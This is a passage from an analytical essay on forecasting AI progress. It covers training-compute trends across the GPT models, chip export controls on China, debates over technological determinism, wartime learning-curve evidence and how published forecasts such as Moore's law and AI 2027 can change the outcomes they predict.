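| GPT-2 | November 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | – | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 163-fold | 9 seconds | 107 days (very uncertain) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 68-fold | 5.4 minutes | 198 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 3-fold | 137 minutes | 187 days |

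The horizon grew about as fast between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as it had between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although computation increased by a factor of three rather than 68. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon grew faster after GPT-4, doubling every 148 days.

Capability stayed near its path because OpenAI switched to a method that had become cheaper, so a forecaster who looked only at capability might wrongly conclude that the decision made no difference. If a developer always puts its next dollar wherever it buys the most improvement, total capability can rise smoothly while spending on each method jumps up and down. If OpenAI had kept to its old method, it would probably have had nothing better than GPT-4.5 to release in August 2025. The capability curve can't show this difference because it includes only the results of the choice OpenAI made.

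Frontier curves also leave out decisions that went badly, since forecasters plot only the models that beat every earlier score. GPT-4.5 never topped Epoch's index, because o1 had scored five points higher ten weeks earlier. xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5 and scored 146.9, never topped it either. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations on Grok 4, seven or eight times as many as OpenAI used on GPT-5. Both models were among the industry's most expensive projects, but their shortfalls don't show in the curve because other projects had succeeded.

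A forecaster who looked only at the computation used to train each GPT model could make the opposite mistake and conclude that progress had stopped. If the algorithms had stayed the same, the estimates of Whitfill and colleagues would imply that training with one fifteenth of the expected computation cuts the time horizon to less than a third of its expected length. But the algorithms had changed, and the trend that broke covered only final training runs, which Epoch AI estimates took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI's total spending on research compute kept growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

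OpenAI's rivals had largely done the same already, so they didn't have to copy it this time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4. It is therefore hard to attribute the break in the trend to OpenAI alone, since the whole industry had found the same cheaper method and was short of the same chips.

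Growth in a substitute can also slow. Epoch argued in September 2025 that post-training couldn't keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's perplexity scores for pre-training fit that forecast. They barely changed for almost three years, while the index rose by more than 25 points. They then improved by a large amount in 2026.

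### The chip export controls

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A forecaster might have expected Chinese developers to fall below their own trend in training computation soon afterwards. In data up to January 2025, the training computation of their largest language models grew 2.9-fold a year, against 4.8-fold elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that they would have needed about two more years to match the scale others had already reached.

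But the controls are very unlikely to have started the slowdown, which begins in Epoch's data in October 2021, a year before them. Another version of the fit puts the break in April 2021, followed by growth of 3.5-fold a year. These dates are only approximate, as the example of April 2024 showed, and Epoch's coverage of Chinese models may be incomplete. The first rules also left a gap, because they allowed the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model behind R1.

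The controls may have prolonged the slowdown and made it harder to reverse. According to Epoch AI, controls on equipment make it costly for China to produce its own chips on the scale that frontier training needs, and developers there still prefer Western chips because Chinese ones have weaker software. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

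Chinese models have trailed American ones on Epoch AI's capability index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored seven points above the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training computation. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) describes better algorithms and training data as a way for China to stay competitive without the best chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether Chinese companies can also compete by hiring talent and by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). It calls their shortage of computation a huge handicap. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as two of the better-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

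A lag of seven months is about what such a shortage should produce, by rough arithmetic. Hampton cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023. Training computation also grew 4.8-fold a year, so effective compute at the frontier grew about 13-fold a year. Two years of growth at 2.9-fold a year multiplies computation by about 8.4, so Chinese developers had roughly an eighth of the computation at the start of 2025. With equally good algorithms, they would be ln 8.4 / ln 12.8 = 0.83 years behind, or ten months. The real shortfall was probably smaller, because many of the best American models used less computation than the trend.

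By the same arithmetic, any effect of the controls would be hard to see in capability. If one group's computation grows 2.9-fold a year and the other's 4.8-fold, the lag increases by only about 2.4 months a year. From October 2022 to January 2025, that is less than six months, even if the controls caused the whole difference in growth. The lag has varied between four and 14 months, so an increase of that size could easily go unnoticed.

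For a restriction, the relevant measure is how soon someone supplies what the government withheld, rather than how soon a rival does the same thing. Nobody has supplied the withheld chips after four years, though rivals have usually matched capability in well under a year. Chinese developers could learn a new method from a paper or a released model, but they couldn't get chip factories that way. The effect of withholding hardware can therefore last much longer than the effect of using a method first, although it may take years to show in capability.

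### How long did the decisions matter?

We can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-3 or had left reasoning models to others. The closest available evidence is how long a rival took to do the same. That time gives only a bound on how much longer each advance would have taken without OpenAI, and whether it is an upper or lower bound depends on how the rival did it.

Suppose a rival publishes a comparable result R months after the leader. If the rival had been working independently, it would have published then anyway, so the leader's decision brought the technology forward by at most R months. The effect could have been smaller, since the leader might otherwise have made the same decision a little later. If the rival started only because the leader had shown that the method worked, it would have taken longer on its own, or might never have tried. In that case, the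 decision brought the technology forward by at least R months, unless someone else would have stepped in sooner.

There is evidence that other developers copied GPT-3. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest factor that sped up similar models, which suggests that DeepMind would have needed at least its actual seven months without that publicity. But Rethink Priorities also guesses that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, another developer would have taken only about six months to develop a comparable model or discover the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This guess can be shorter than DeepMind's actual time because discovering the laws takes less work than training the model.

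For reasoning models, the reports of November 2024 fit both explanations. Some of OpenAI's rivals may have started before o1-preview, since all of them had seen larger models disappoint. But they could also have noticed its success and changed direction in the two months after its release. The estimate that OpenAI's head start was worth 5 or 6 points on the index assumes that the rivals would have kept to the same dates without it, so OpenAI's decision had a larger effect if they copied it.

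A decision can also keep affecting the field after rivals have matched it. By the time DeepMind trained Gopher, a comparable model, OpenAI's GPT-3 had already drawn attention and money to large language models. Without GPT-3, developers might have spent several years on something else, and the lag between GPT-3 and Gopher can't measure that effect.

The four cases are also a biased sample. They are well known only because a measured trend changed or because people expected it to. If a company's board rejected a similar proposal in 2019, there is no model to test and no way to measure how quickly rivals responded.

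## Would the same technology have come anyway?

Rivals matched GPT-3 and the first reasoning models quickly enough to suggest that the technology would have come anyway and that nobody's decision mattered much. People usually call this view technological determinism. In its strong form, the view is that technology develops by its own logic, and companies and governments can only go along or fall behind. A forecaster who accepted this could extend the trend and ignore what boards and presidents decide.

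### Repeated invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue for the strong form of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They gain if readers believe full automation will happen regardless of who works on it, so their evidence should be checked closely.

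People who argue that the same technology would have come anyway begin with inventors who reached the same result at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

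Isolated societies also arrived at similar technologies. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials, professional armies and the number zero. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, so societies that face it end up with much the same technology.

Their example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. A gap of about two years is long for an AI forecast, though short in the history of technology. In two years, the time horizon grows 11-fold if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four. Nvidia's revenue also depends on how many chips customers chose to buy, so the 2020 date already reflects many people's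 decisions.

Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence that a technology would have come anyway when few people are able to invent it. Suppose N teams work independently on the same problem, and each has the same small chance p of solving it in any month. The first solution then takes about 1/(Np) months on average. If one team gives up, the expected wait grows by a factor of N/(N − 1). The wait is 0.1% longer if there were a thousand teams, 25% longer if there were five, and twice as long if there were two. Inventors in the nineteenth century could often work on modest budgets, so N was probably large for the telephone. Only about five developers have the computing power for frontier AI, and a law or a financial crash could stop all of them at once.

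### Objections to determinism

In *Technocalvinism*, a guest post for the Cosmos Institute, Drago argues that societies have often had everything they needed for a technology without using it. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. The Maya built a road more than sixty miles long and used no wheeled vehicles on it. The ancient Greeks made a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

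A determinist can reply that carts did eventually reach Mexico. Drago objects that this reply makes the theory impossible to test, since any missing technology might still turn up later. He sees the same flaw in the claim that restraint fails when a technology offers a decisive advantage. If the only evidence of a decisive advantage is that someone built the technology, the claim is true by definition.

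Drago's examples come from societies that had little contact, so they may be weak evidence about a world where researchers read each other's papers within days. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that invention follows quickly once the ingredients exist, and a forecaster needs to know how long that takes.

Drago also gives examples from AI. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wealthy donors gave OpenAI a billion dollars when it was a nonprofit and could promise them no return. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most of its staff doubted that it would succeed. Drago thinks these choices brought general AI decades closer, but he doesn't estimate how long others would have taken to do the same, so "decades" is little more than a guess. He also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs and expects a very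 large market for AI tools that help people stay in work.

Another objection is that determinists treat humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed. Countries and companies now mostly act separately, and each fears losing out if it holds back. If they became better at making and enforcing agreements, they could choose which technologies to pursue. This objection matters more to a forecast for 2050 than to one for 2028, because governments would need time to build the institutions this would require.

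### Why competition makes technology look unstoppable

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that rivalry between people can make technology seem to run by itself, even though people make every decision. In a February 2025 interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, he said that technology merely opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may choose to ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Dafoe had set out this theory, called military–economic adaptationism, in 2015.

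The theory also implies that the pressure to adopt a technology weakens when a country loses little by holding out. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and only one adopts a technology that adds g to its yearly growth rate. After t years, the other country's economy is e^(−gt) times the size of its rival's. If g is 0.1%, the country that held out is only 3% behind after 30 years, but if g is 10%, its economy is about half the size of its rival's after seven.

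Distance and secrecy can also weaken the pressure. Japan stayed largely isolated for more than two centuries after its civil wars, and managed fairly well until American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. China kept silk-making from spreading west for several centuries, although anyone who learned the method could have made a fortune. A small group of competitors may also watch one another closely enough to hold back together.

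Competition of this kind can't start until someone has adopted the technology. Some group will nearly always try a cheap technology. A frontier training run is so expensive that only a few companies can go first, so a forecast of the frontier depends much more on individual decisions than a forecast of how AI spreads afterwards does.

### Whether, in what order and when

Determinists can mean that a technology will come eventually, that technologies come in a fixed order, or that each comes at about a fixed time. Barnett and colleagues defend the first claim most firmly. They write that people who ban or resist a technology "will only delay the inevitable", and they accept that delay may be possible. They also describe their own choice as whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, but if a start-up can hasten a technology, its arrival date isn't fixed.

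A timeline forecast is about when a technology will arrive, and that date can move a long way with little effect on whether it arrives at all. Suppose a technology has a 7% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median wait is then about 10 years, and the chance that it arrives within a century is 99.9%. If restraint cuts the yearly chance to 3.5%, the median wait doubles to about 20 years, but the chance within a century is still 97%. A forecaster who ignored the restraint would put the median date about 10 years too early, even though a determinist who called the technology inevitable would look right in either case.

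*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described "technodeterminist", makes a similar point about delay. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must run down to the valley floor, but the reply points out that some water has stayed frozen for more than a million years. It also argues that even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence displaced millions of people in India.

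When one invention depends on another, their order is fixed. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. When neither depends on the other, people can choose which to develop first, and Drago gives the example of tools for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The order can also affect when later advances arrive. They may come sooner if developers automate AI research before accounting.

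### Technologies that people held back

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the country would have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by the end of the century. It ended up with about 100. Orders fell sharply after 1973 as growth in electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose, so regulation and public opposition were only part of the reason for the shortfall.

Barnett and colleagues don't count nuclear power as evidence that people can control technology, because coal, gas and other sources could replace it at nearly the same price. Those substitutes may explain why the restraint lasted, but a forecast of 1,000 reactors would still have been wrong. A forecast of total electricity supply would have been much closer. Similarly, OpenAI's switch from larger training runs to reasoning methods broke the trend in computation but hardly changed the trend in capability.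 AI as a whole would be harder to replace, because the main substitute for an AI worker is a human one, and giving up AI would be expensive if it becomes much cheaper than people.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample. It has been technically feasible for about a generation, and nobody is known to have done it. They explain that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so people have given up very little so far by holding back. This is plausible, since a clone of a great physicist would still need 20 or 30 years to grow up and learn physics. But a delay of one generation would ruin almost any current AI forecast, even if the technology eventually came.

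Nuclear weapons are a harder case because they give their owners a large and immediate advantage. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now. South Africa built a few and dismantled them. The world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak, so anyone who extrapolated its growth in the 1970s would have greatly overestimated it.

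Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as their main evidence that restraint fails, because many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent it. Few countries have joined the original owners, so restraint looks successful by that measure, but nobody prevented the first bomb, and the leading powers went on to build far more destructive ones. Limits that hold back only followers wouldn't slow the most advanced AI developers. Kennedy's warning is therefore a better guide to how many countries will have the most advanced AI than to when the first one will.

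Barnett and colleagues also list restrictions that failed. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and prosecuted developers, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In both cases a government was trying to stop others from copying something that already existed, and most of what got out was information. Algorithms can also get out as information, but large numbers of advanced chips can't.

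Both sides choose their cases in ways that favour their conclusions. A historian who studies inventions will find that many had two inventors, but won't find the useful devices that nobody built. Suppose that 100 inventions were feasible and valuable in some year, and that 40 were made by two teams, 20 by one team and 40 by nobody. The historian would find that two thirds of the recorded inventions had more than one inventor, but wouldn't see that 40% of the opportunities were missed.

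Other errors make choice look more important than it was. A team that is a few months behind often gives up when a rival publishes, so the records miss many inventions that would soon have had a second inventor. And when a technology never appears, people may credit restraint even though the technology would have been useless or unaffordable. A fair test would take a list of technologies that experts had judged feasible and valuable at a given date and track what happened to each one. Because the experts would judge value in advance, the test would also meet Drago's objection that determinists judge it by what happened later.

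### Time against effort in wartime factories

Even a fair sample of cases would not show how much progress depends on effort and how much would come with time anyway. To separate the two, researchers need a period in which effort rose and fell rather than growing steadily with time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American production during the Second World War.

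In most industries, the effects of effort and time are nearly impossible to separate. Economists use the term "learning curve" for the tendency of costs to fall as cumulative output (the total number of units ever made) rises. But falling costs can also raise output by increasing demand. What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* gives an example in which solar panels get 20% cheaper every two years for reasons unrelated to production, and every 20% price cut doubles demand. Cumulative output then also doubles every two years, and a chart will show costs falling by 20% with each doubling. The chart would look the same if making more panels had caused the drop in cost.

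Lafond and colleagues use a model from the economist William Nordhaus that allows for both causes. If c is the cost of a unit, Z is cumulative output and t is time, then

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here a measures how fast costs fall with time alone, and b measures how much they fall as output accumulates. In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes

rate at which cost falls = a + b × growth rate of Z

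Demand may depend on cost as well. Suppose sales grow at a rate d for outside reasons, and each 1% fall in cost adds ε% to sales. If everything grows steadily, an analyst who credits the whole fall in cost to output will estimate b as

(a + bd) / (d + aε)

If output has no effect, so that b is zero, the estimate is still positive. In the solar example, d is also zero, so the estimate is 1/ε, which depends on the customers and not on the factories.

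The war removed most of this problem, because the armed forces ordered what they needed to win and worried much less about price. The US Army had fewer than 190,000 men in September 1939, and defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942. Orders also fell as the fighting changed, which helps to separate the effect of output from the effect of time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car fell throughout.

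Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified handbook. One gives monthly labour hours per unit for 152 series, mostly for aircraft. Another gives an early and a late cost for each of 523 military products. The last gives monthly contract prices for branches of the War Department, of which the main analysis uses seven. The table shows what they found. The final column is calculated from the shares, and gives the time that the same fall in cost would have taken if only the time trend had been at work:

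| Measure | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output | Share of the decline due to time | Share due to output | Time needed without the effect of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% | 67% | 3.0 times as long |
| Cost per unit | 4% | 60% | 40% | 1.7 times as long |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% | 46% | 1.8 times as long |

On these estimates, most of the savings would have come anyway, but much later. Labour hours fell by about 6.6% a month, fast enough to halve in about 10 months. With time alone, they would have fallen by 2.2% a month and taken more than two and a half years to halve. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise concludes that time and experience mattered in roughly similar proportions.

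The faster production grows, the larger the share of the decline attributed to effort rather than time. Cumulative output in the labour data rose by about 20% a month. If it had risen by 5% a month, with the same a and b, the decline would have been slower, and time would have accounted for 67% of it instead of 33%.

The results for labour hours are the most reliable. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each category of contract to have its own time trend, the effect of output on contract prices disappeared, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out their original estimate. The shares attributed to time and output also depend on how much of each product factories had made before the war, which the researchers often had to guess. They found that only implausible guesses would raise time's share above about 70%. The effect of output also varied widely between products.

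They couldn't measure research spending on each product, which grew quickly during the war and may have made the effects of both time and output look larger than they were. Without the war, the time trend might have been slower. Cumulative output may also be a proxy for other causes of improvement. An earlier study of Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced, found that most of the improvement in labour productivity came from extra machinery, and that researchers had greatly overestimated the effect of practice.

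### How far the wartime result applies to AI

AI forecasters have the same problem that the war solved for military production. Research compute has risen steadily for years, so a model based on compute and one based on the date can fit the past equally well. Their forecasts would also be almost the same as long as spending stays on trend. What's New Under the Sun describes a comparison of this kind for 51 products and technologies, in which forecasts based on cumulative output and on time were similarly accurate in most cases.

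The two kinds of model differ only when someone changes the effort. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because all progress depends on research compute. If a share f depends on it and the rest comes with time, the horizon grows at 1 − f/2 times its old rate. The table applies this to a time horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, using the lowest and highest wartime shares for comparison:

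| Share of progress that depends on research compute | Doubling time after its growth halves | Wait for a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None (a pure time trend) | 4 months | 15 months |
| 40% | 5 months | 19 months |
| 67% | 6 months | 23 months |
| All (Whitfill and colleagues) | 8 months | 30 months |

The wartime shares are only a rough guide here, because they measure how cheaply factories made existing designs. Boeing, for example, largely fixed the design of its B-17 bomber after building only 134, and went on to build nearly 7,000. AI developers keep changing the design, and they aim to build something no one could build before at any price. What's New Under the Sun warns against relying on learning by doing when a technology needs a completely new structure or manufacturing method. Experience could therefore matter less for AI. But developers also pay for research directly,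 and research may respond to extra money more strongly than factory practice does.

The time share also includes progress that somebody has to work for. In the wartime study, the time trend includes anything that improved all the products regardless of their own output, such as better methods borrowed from other industries. A single aircraft factory could benefit from other people's work, which would continue whatever the factory did. For one AI developer, much of what seems to come with time is work by its rivals, university researchers and chip designers. Most of this work would continue if that developer alone cut its spending, but much of it would stop if every leading developer cut spending together, so f would be higher for the group than for any one member.

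A forecaster could estimate f for AI if one large developer cut its research compute for a long period while the rest of the field carried on. Ford's output of armoured cars stayed below its peak for more than a year, so Lafond and colleagues had many months of data at lower production. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training is far too short to give a useful estimate.

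## What happens when the actors respond to the forecast?

In wartime, the armed forces ordered aircraft because they needed them, regardless of cost forecasts. But AI developers, investors and officials can read forecasts of AI progress before deciding what to do. Social scientists call a forecast reflexive if publishing it changes the outcome, whether that makes the forecast come true or fail.

### How Moore's law became a target

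In 1965 Gordon Moore plotted the number of components on a chip and saw that it was doubling every year. He extended the line for ten years, from about 60 components to about 64,000. In Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview, he recalled that he mainly wanted to show that chips would make electronics cheap, and that his argument didn't depend on the line being precise. The industry followed the line more closely than he had imagined. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years.

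By 1997 Moore thought that in one respect his law had "become a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip makers knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. He also thought the law had greatly helped Japanese companies. Once they understood that each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last, they knew what to build next and became formidable competitors.

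Sarma and colleagues describe how the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped firms, investors and governments coordinate their plans.

Staying on the curve became expensive. Intel, which Moore had co-founded, raised its research spending from about $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion in a single year. Advances that engineers had once made fairly casually now took teams of PhDs. By 1997 Intel had factories that cost more than $2.5 billion each, although people had once worried that only a couple of companies could afford a billion-dollar factory.

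Moore's testimony can't show what would have happened without the target. The sociologist Robert Merton coined "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a belief that is false at first and comes true because people act on it (Biggs, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, 2011). Moore's forecast, by contrast, may have been true anyway, and van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* raises the question of whether the progress was inevitable. The first ten years of doublings came well before the roadmaps of the 1990s, so the roadmaps didn't create the trend, but they probably helped to sustain it as it became more expensive.

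If every company expects its rivals to stay on a published curve, each has a strong reason to stay on it too. This weakens the simple objection to extrapolation, which assumes that a trend doesn't influence the actors' choices. If the spending of four equal companies varied independently by 20% each, their total would vary by 10%. If a shared target cut each company's variation to 5%, the total would vary by only 2.5%. A few companies can therefore keep a trend going, and this may be easier for them than for a thousand companies because they can watch one another closely. But if they all stopped believing in the curve, they would probably all cut back at once.

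### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI will automate its own development within two years, and the forecast alarms a government enough that it bans such automation. The forecast then fails because the government took it seriously. Someone who later checked only whether the automation happened on time would count the forecast as an ordinary mistake.

Some forecasters want the actors to prove their forecast wrong. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, so they presumably hope governments will delay superintelligence past 2030.

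Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is a partial example of an actor responding to a forecast. Anthropic said that no incident prompted the delay. According to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), Amodei said that current systems can't yet build their successors independently but might be able to soon. Anthropic therefore slowed down partly because of something it expected. But Amodei has inside information and makes his own forecasts, so his decision doesn't show that a published forecast changed his mind.

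### Have published forecasts changed AI progress?

A forecast changes progress only if someone with influence acts differently because of it and rivals don't cancel the effect. It is much easier to find out who read a forecast than what they would have done without it.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based the scenario in *AI 2027* partly on trend extrapolation. They said that their goal was "predictive accuracy", but they also hoped to start a conversation about steering toward better futures. Millions of people read it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In an interview quoted by Faster, Please!, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know.

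Even if the scenario influenced Vance, it isn't clear in which direction. It describes a race between the United States and China, so an official could take it as a reason to speed up or to negotiate a pause.

Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, also told the Senate in September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. Earlier that month, more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for the industry to slow down. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz found "almost no substantive response" from the government.

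Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75% as of July 2026. The slower pace is poor evidence that the scenario slowed anyone down, because OpenAI and Anthropic didn't start pausing training until August, and its predicted pace may have been too fast from the start.

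Investors have seen METR's chart, but they can also see AI companies' revenue growing, so it is hard to say how much less they would have spent on AI without the chart.

Measures like METR's have also entered policy advice. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reassess their plans if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks or automate more than half of AI research. They also list time horizons among the indicators to watch. If a government adopted this recommendation, METR's chart would directly affect when officials reconsidered their policy. Anyone who forecast a horizon of several weeks would then also have to consider how the government would respond.

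Investors who believe a forecast of rapid AI progress can speed up that progress by funding it, but buying existing shares gives a company no new money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who is now an investor, became known for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that extrapolated AI trends to human-level systems around 2027. Vesti.bg's *Изтекло писмо за ИИ* reports that a leaked letter of his from November 2026 predicts artificial general intelligence between mid-2027 and the end of 2028, unless serious technical obstacles arise or regulation slows progress. The article is second-hand, and it doesn't show that Aschenbrenner's investments increased anyone's research compute.

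### How a public forecast can still be right

People's reactions to a published forecast can change the outcome, but the forecast can still be correct if the forecaster allows for them. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed this, and the economist Herbert Simon reached a similar result for election polls the same year.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out the argument in one equation. If P is the public forecast and p is the outcome, then

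p = R(P)

where R describes how people react. A correct forecast is a fixed point, a value at which R(P) = P. One must exist if R is continuous and bounded. Suppose, for example, that the outcome always lies between 0 and 10. A forecast of 0 can't be too high and a forecast of 10 can't be too low. If the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0 to 10, the two must be equal somewhere along the way.

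For AI, let f be the number of times a year that a forecaster says the time horizon will double. If developers and investors try to keep up with the forecast, the actual number might be 1 + 0.6f. If a higher forecast provokes more restrictions, it might be 4 − 0.6f. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Announced doublings a year | Actual doublings if people keep up | Actual doublings under a backlash |
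|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The self-consistent forecast is 2.5 in both cases. In the first, solving f = 1 + 0.6f gives f = 1 / 0.4. In the second, solving f = 4 − 0.6f gives f = 4 / 1.6.

If the forecaster announces 2, the forecast is off by only 0.2 when people try to keep up with it, but by 0.8 when there is a backlash. A forecaster's record can therefore overstate their skill when people help the forecasts come true, and understate it when people act to prevent what was forecast.

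The forecaster can find 2.5 by trial and error if people react mildly enough. Under the backlash, starting with a forecast of 2 and announcing each outcome as the next forecast gives 2.8, 2.32, 2.61 and 2.44, each closer to 2.5 than the last. With a stronger backlash, such as 5.5 − 1.2f, the correct forecast is still 2.5, but the same method gives 3.1, 1.78 and 3.36, each further from it.

The proof requires R to have no jumps, which is less likely when only a few actors decide. If a thousand companies each react at a slightly different point, their combined response changes smoothly. A single government might do nothing until a forecast crosses some threshold and then impose a cap. Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year if the forecast is below 2.5 doublings, but a forecast of 2.5 or more triggers a cap that allows only one. Then every forecast is wrong, because forecasting three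 doublings triggers the cap and forecasting one does not.

The forecaster might do better by announcing a probability. If announcing a chance q of fast progress makes the government impose the cap with probability q, the chance of fast progress becomes 1 − q, so the forecast is correct when q = 1 − q, or 50%. This works only if the government's chance of acting rises smoothly with the announced probability.

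Jumps can also create more than one correct forecast. Suppose investors pay for three doublings a year if the forecast is at least 2, but only one if it is lower. A forecast of either 1 or 3 would then come true, and a forecaster whom everyone believed could set the pace of AI progress by choosing which to publish. Palacio-Vera finds something similar in groups whose members do whatever they expect the others to do, such as depositors in a bank run. There, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even if nobody could have made a correct one in private.

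The forecaster also has to know how far people will believe the announcement. Suppose they give it half the weight and give the other half to their own expectation of two doublings. The self-consistent forecast is then about 2.3 if they try to keep up and 2.6 if there is a backlash. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

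### Robert Lucas's critique

People also adjust their plans to the policies they expect. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this to challenge the models that governments relied on to compare policies. He argued that the relationships in those models come from people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. If a new policy changes their expectations, it can also change the relationships that economists estimated under the old policy.

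Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Past data seemed to show that economies produced more when prices rose faster, so a government might think it could raise output permanently by allowing more inflation. In his model, sellers produce more because they mistake some of the general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods. If inflation stays high, they come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

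More volatile inflation also weakens the relationship. If general prices and the relative prices of goods have equal variance, sellers attribute half of any surprise price rise to demand for their own product. If the variance of general prices triples, they attribute only a quarter to it.

Lucas thought his critique was fundamental to evaluating policy but only occasionally important for short-term forecasting. Forecasters could keep their models accurate in the short run by adjusting them to recent errors. AI forecasters do something similar when they extrapolate from the doubling time since 2024 instead of the one since 2019. This may well improve a forecast for next spring, but they can't use it to predict how fast AI would progress under a law that didn't exist when the data were collected.

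Outside China, developers have produced most record-setting models without major limits on computation. They bought chips and chose research projects assuming they could keep training larger models. The fitted line includes the effects of that assumption, so a forecaster can't predict progress under a cap just by lowering computation and holding everything else fixed.

Suppose a law froze the computation used for each training run but let the computation used for experiments keep growing. The estimates of Whitfill and colleagues, which come from years without such a cap, imply that the time horizon would grow at about half its old rate. But developers would have more reason to look for algorithms that need less training, which might make progress faster than that. Investors might also expect lower profits and pay for fewer chips, which would make it slower. We can't tell from the old data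 which effect would be larger.

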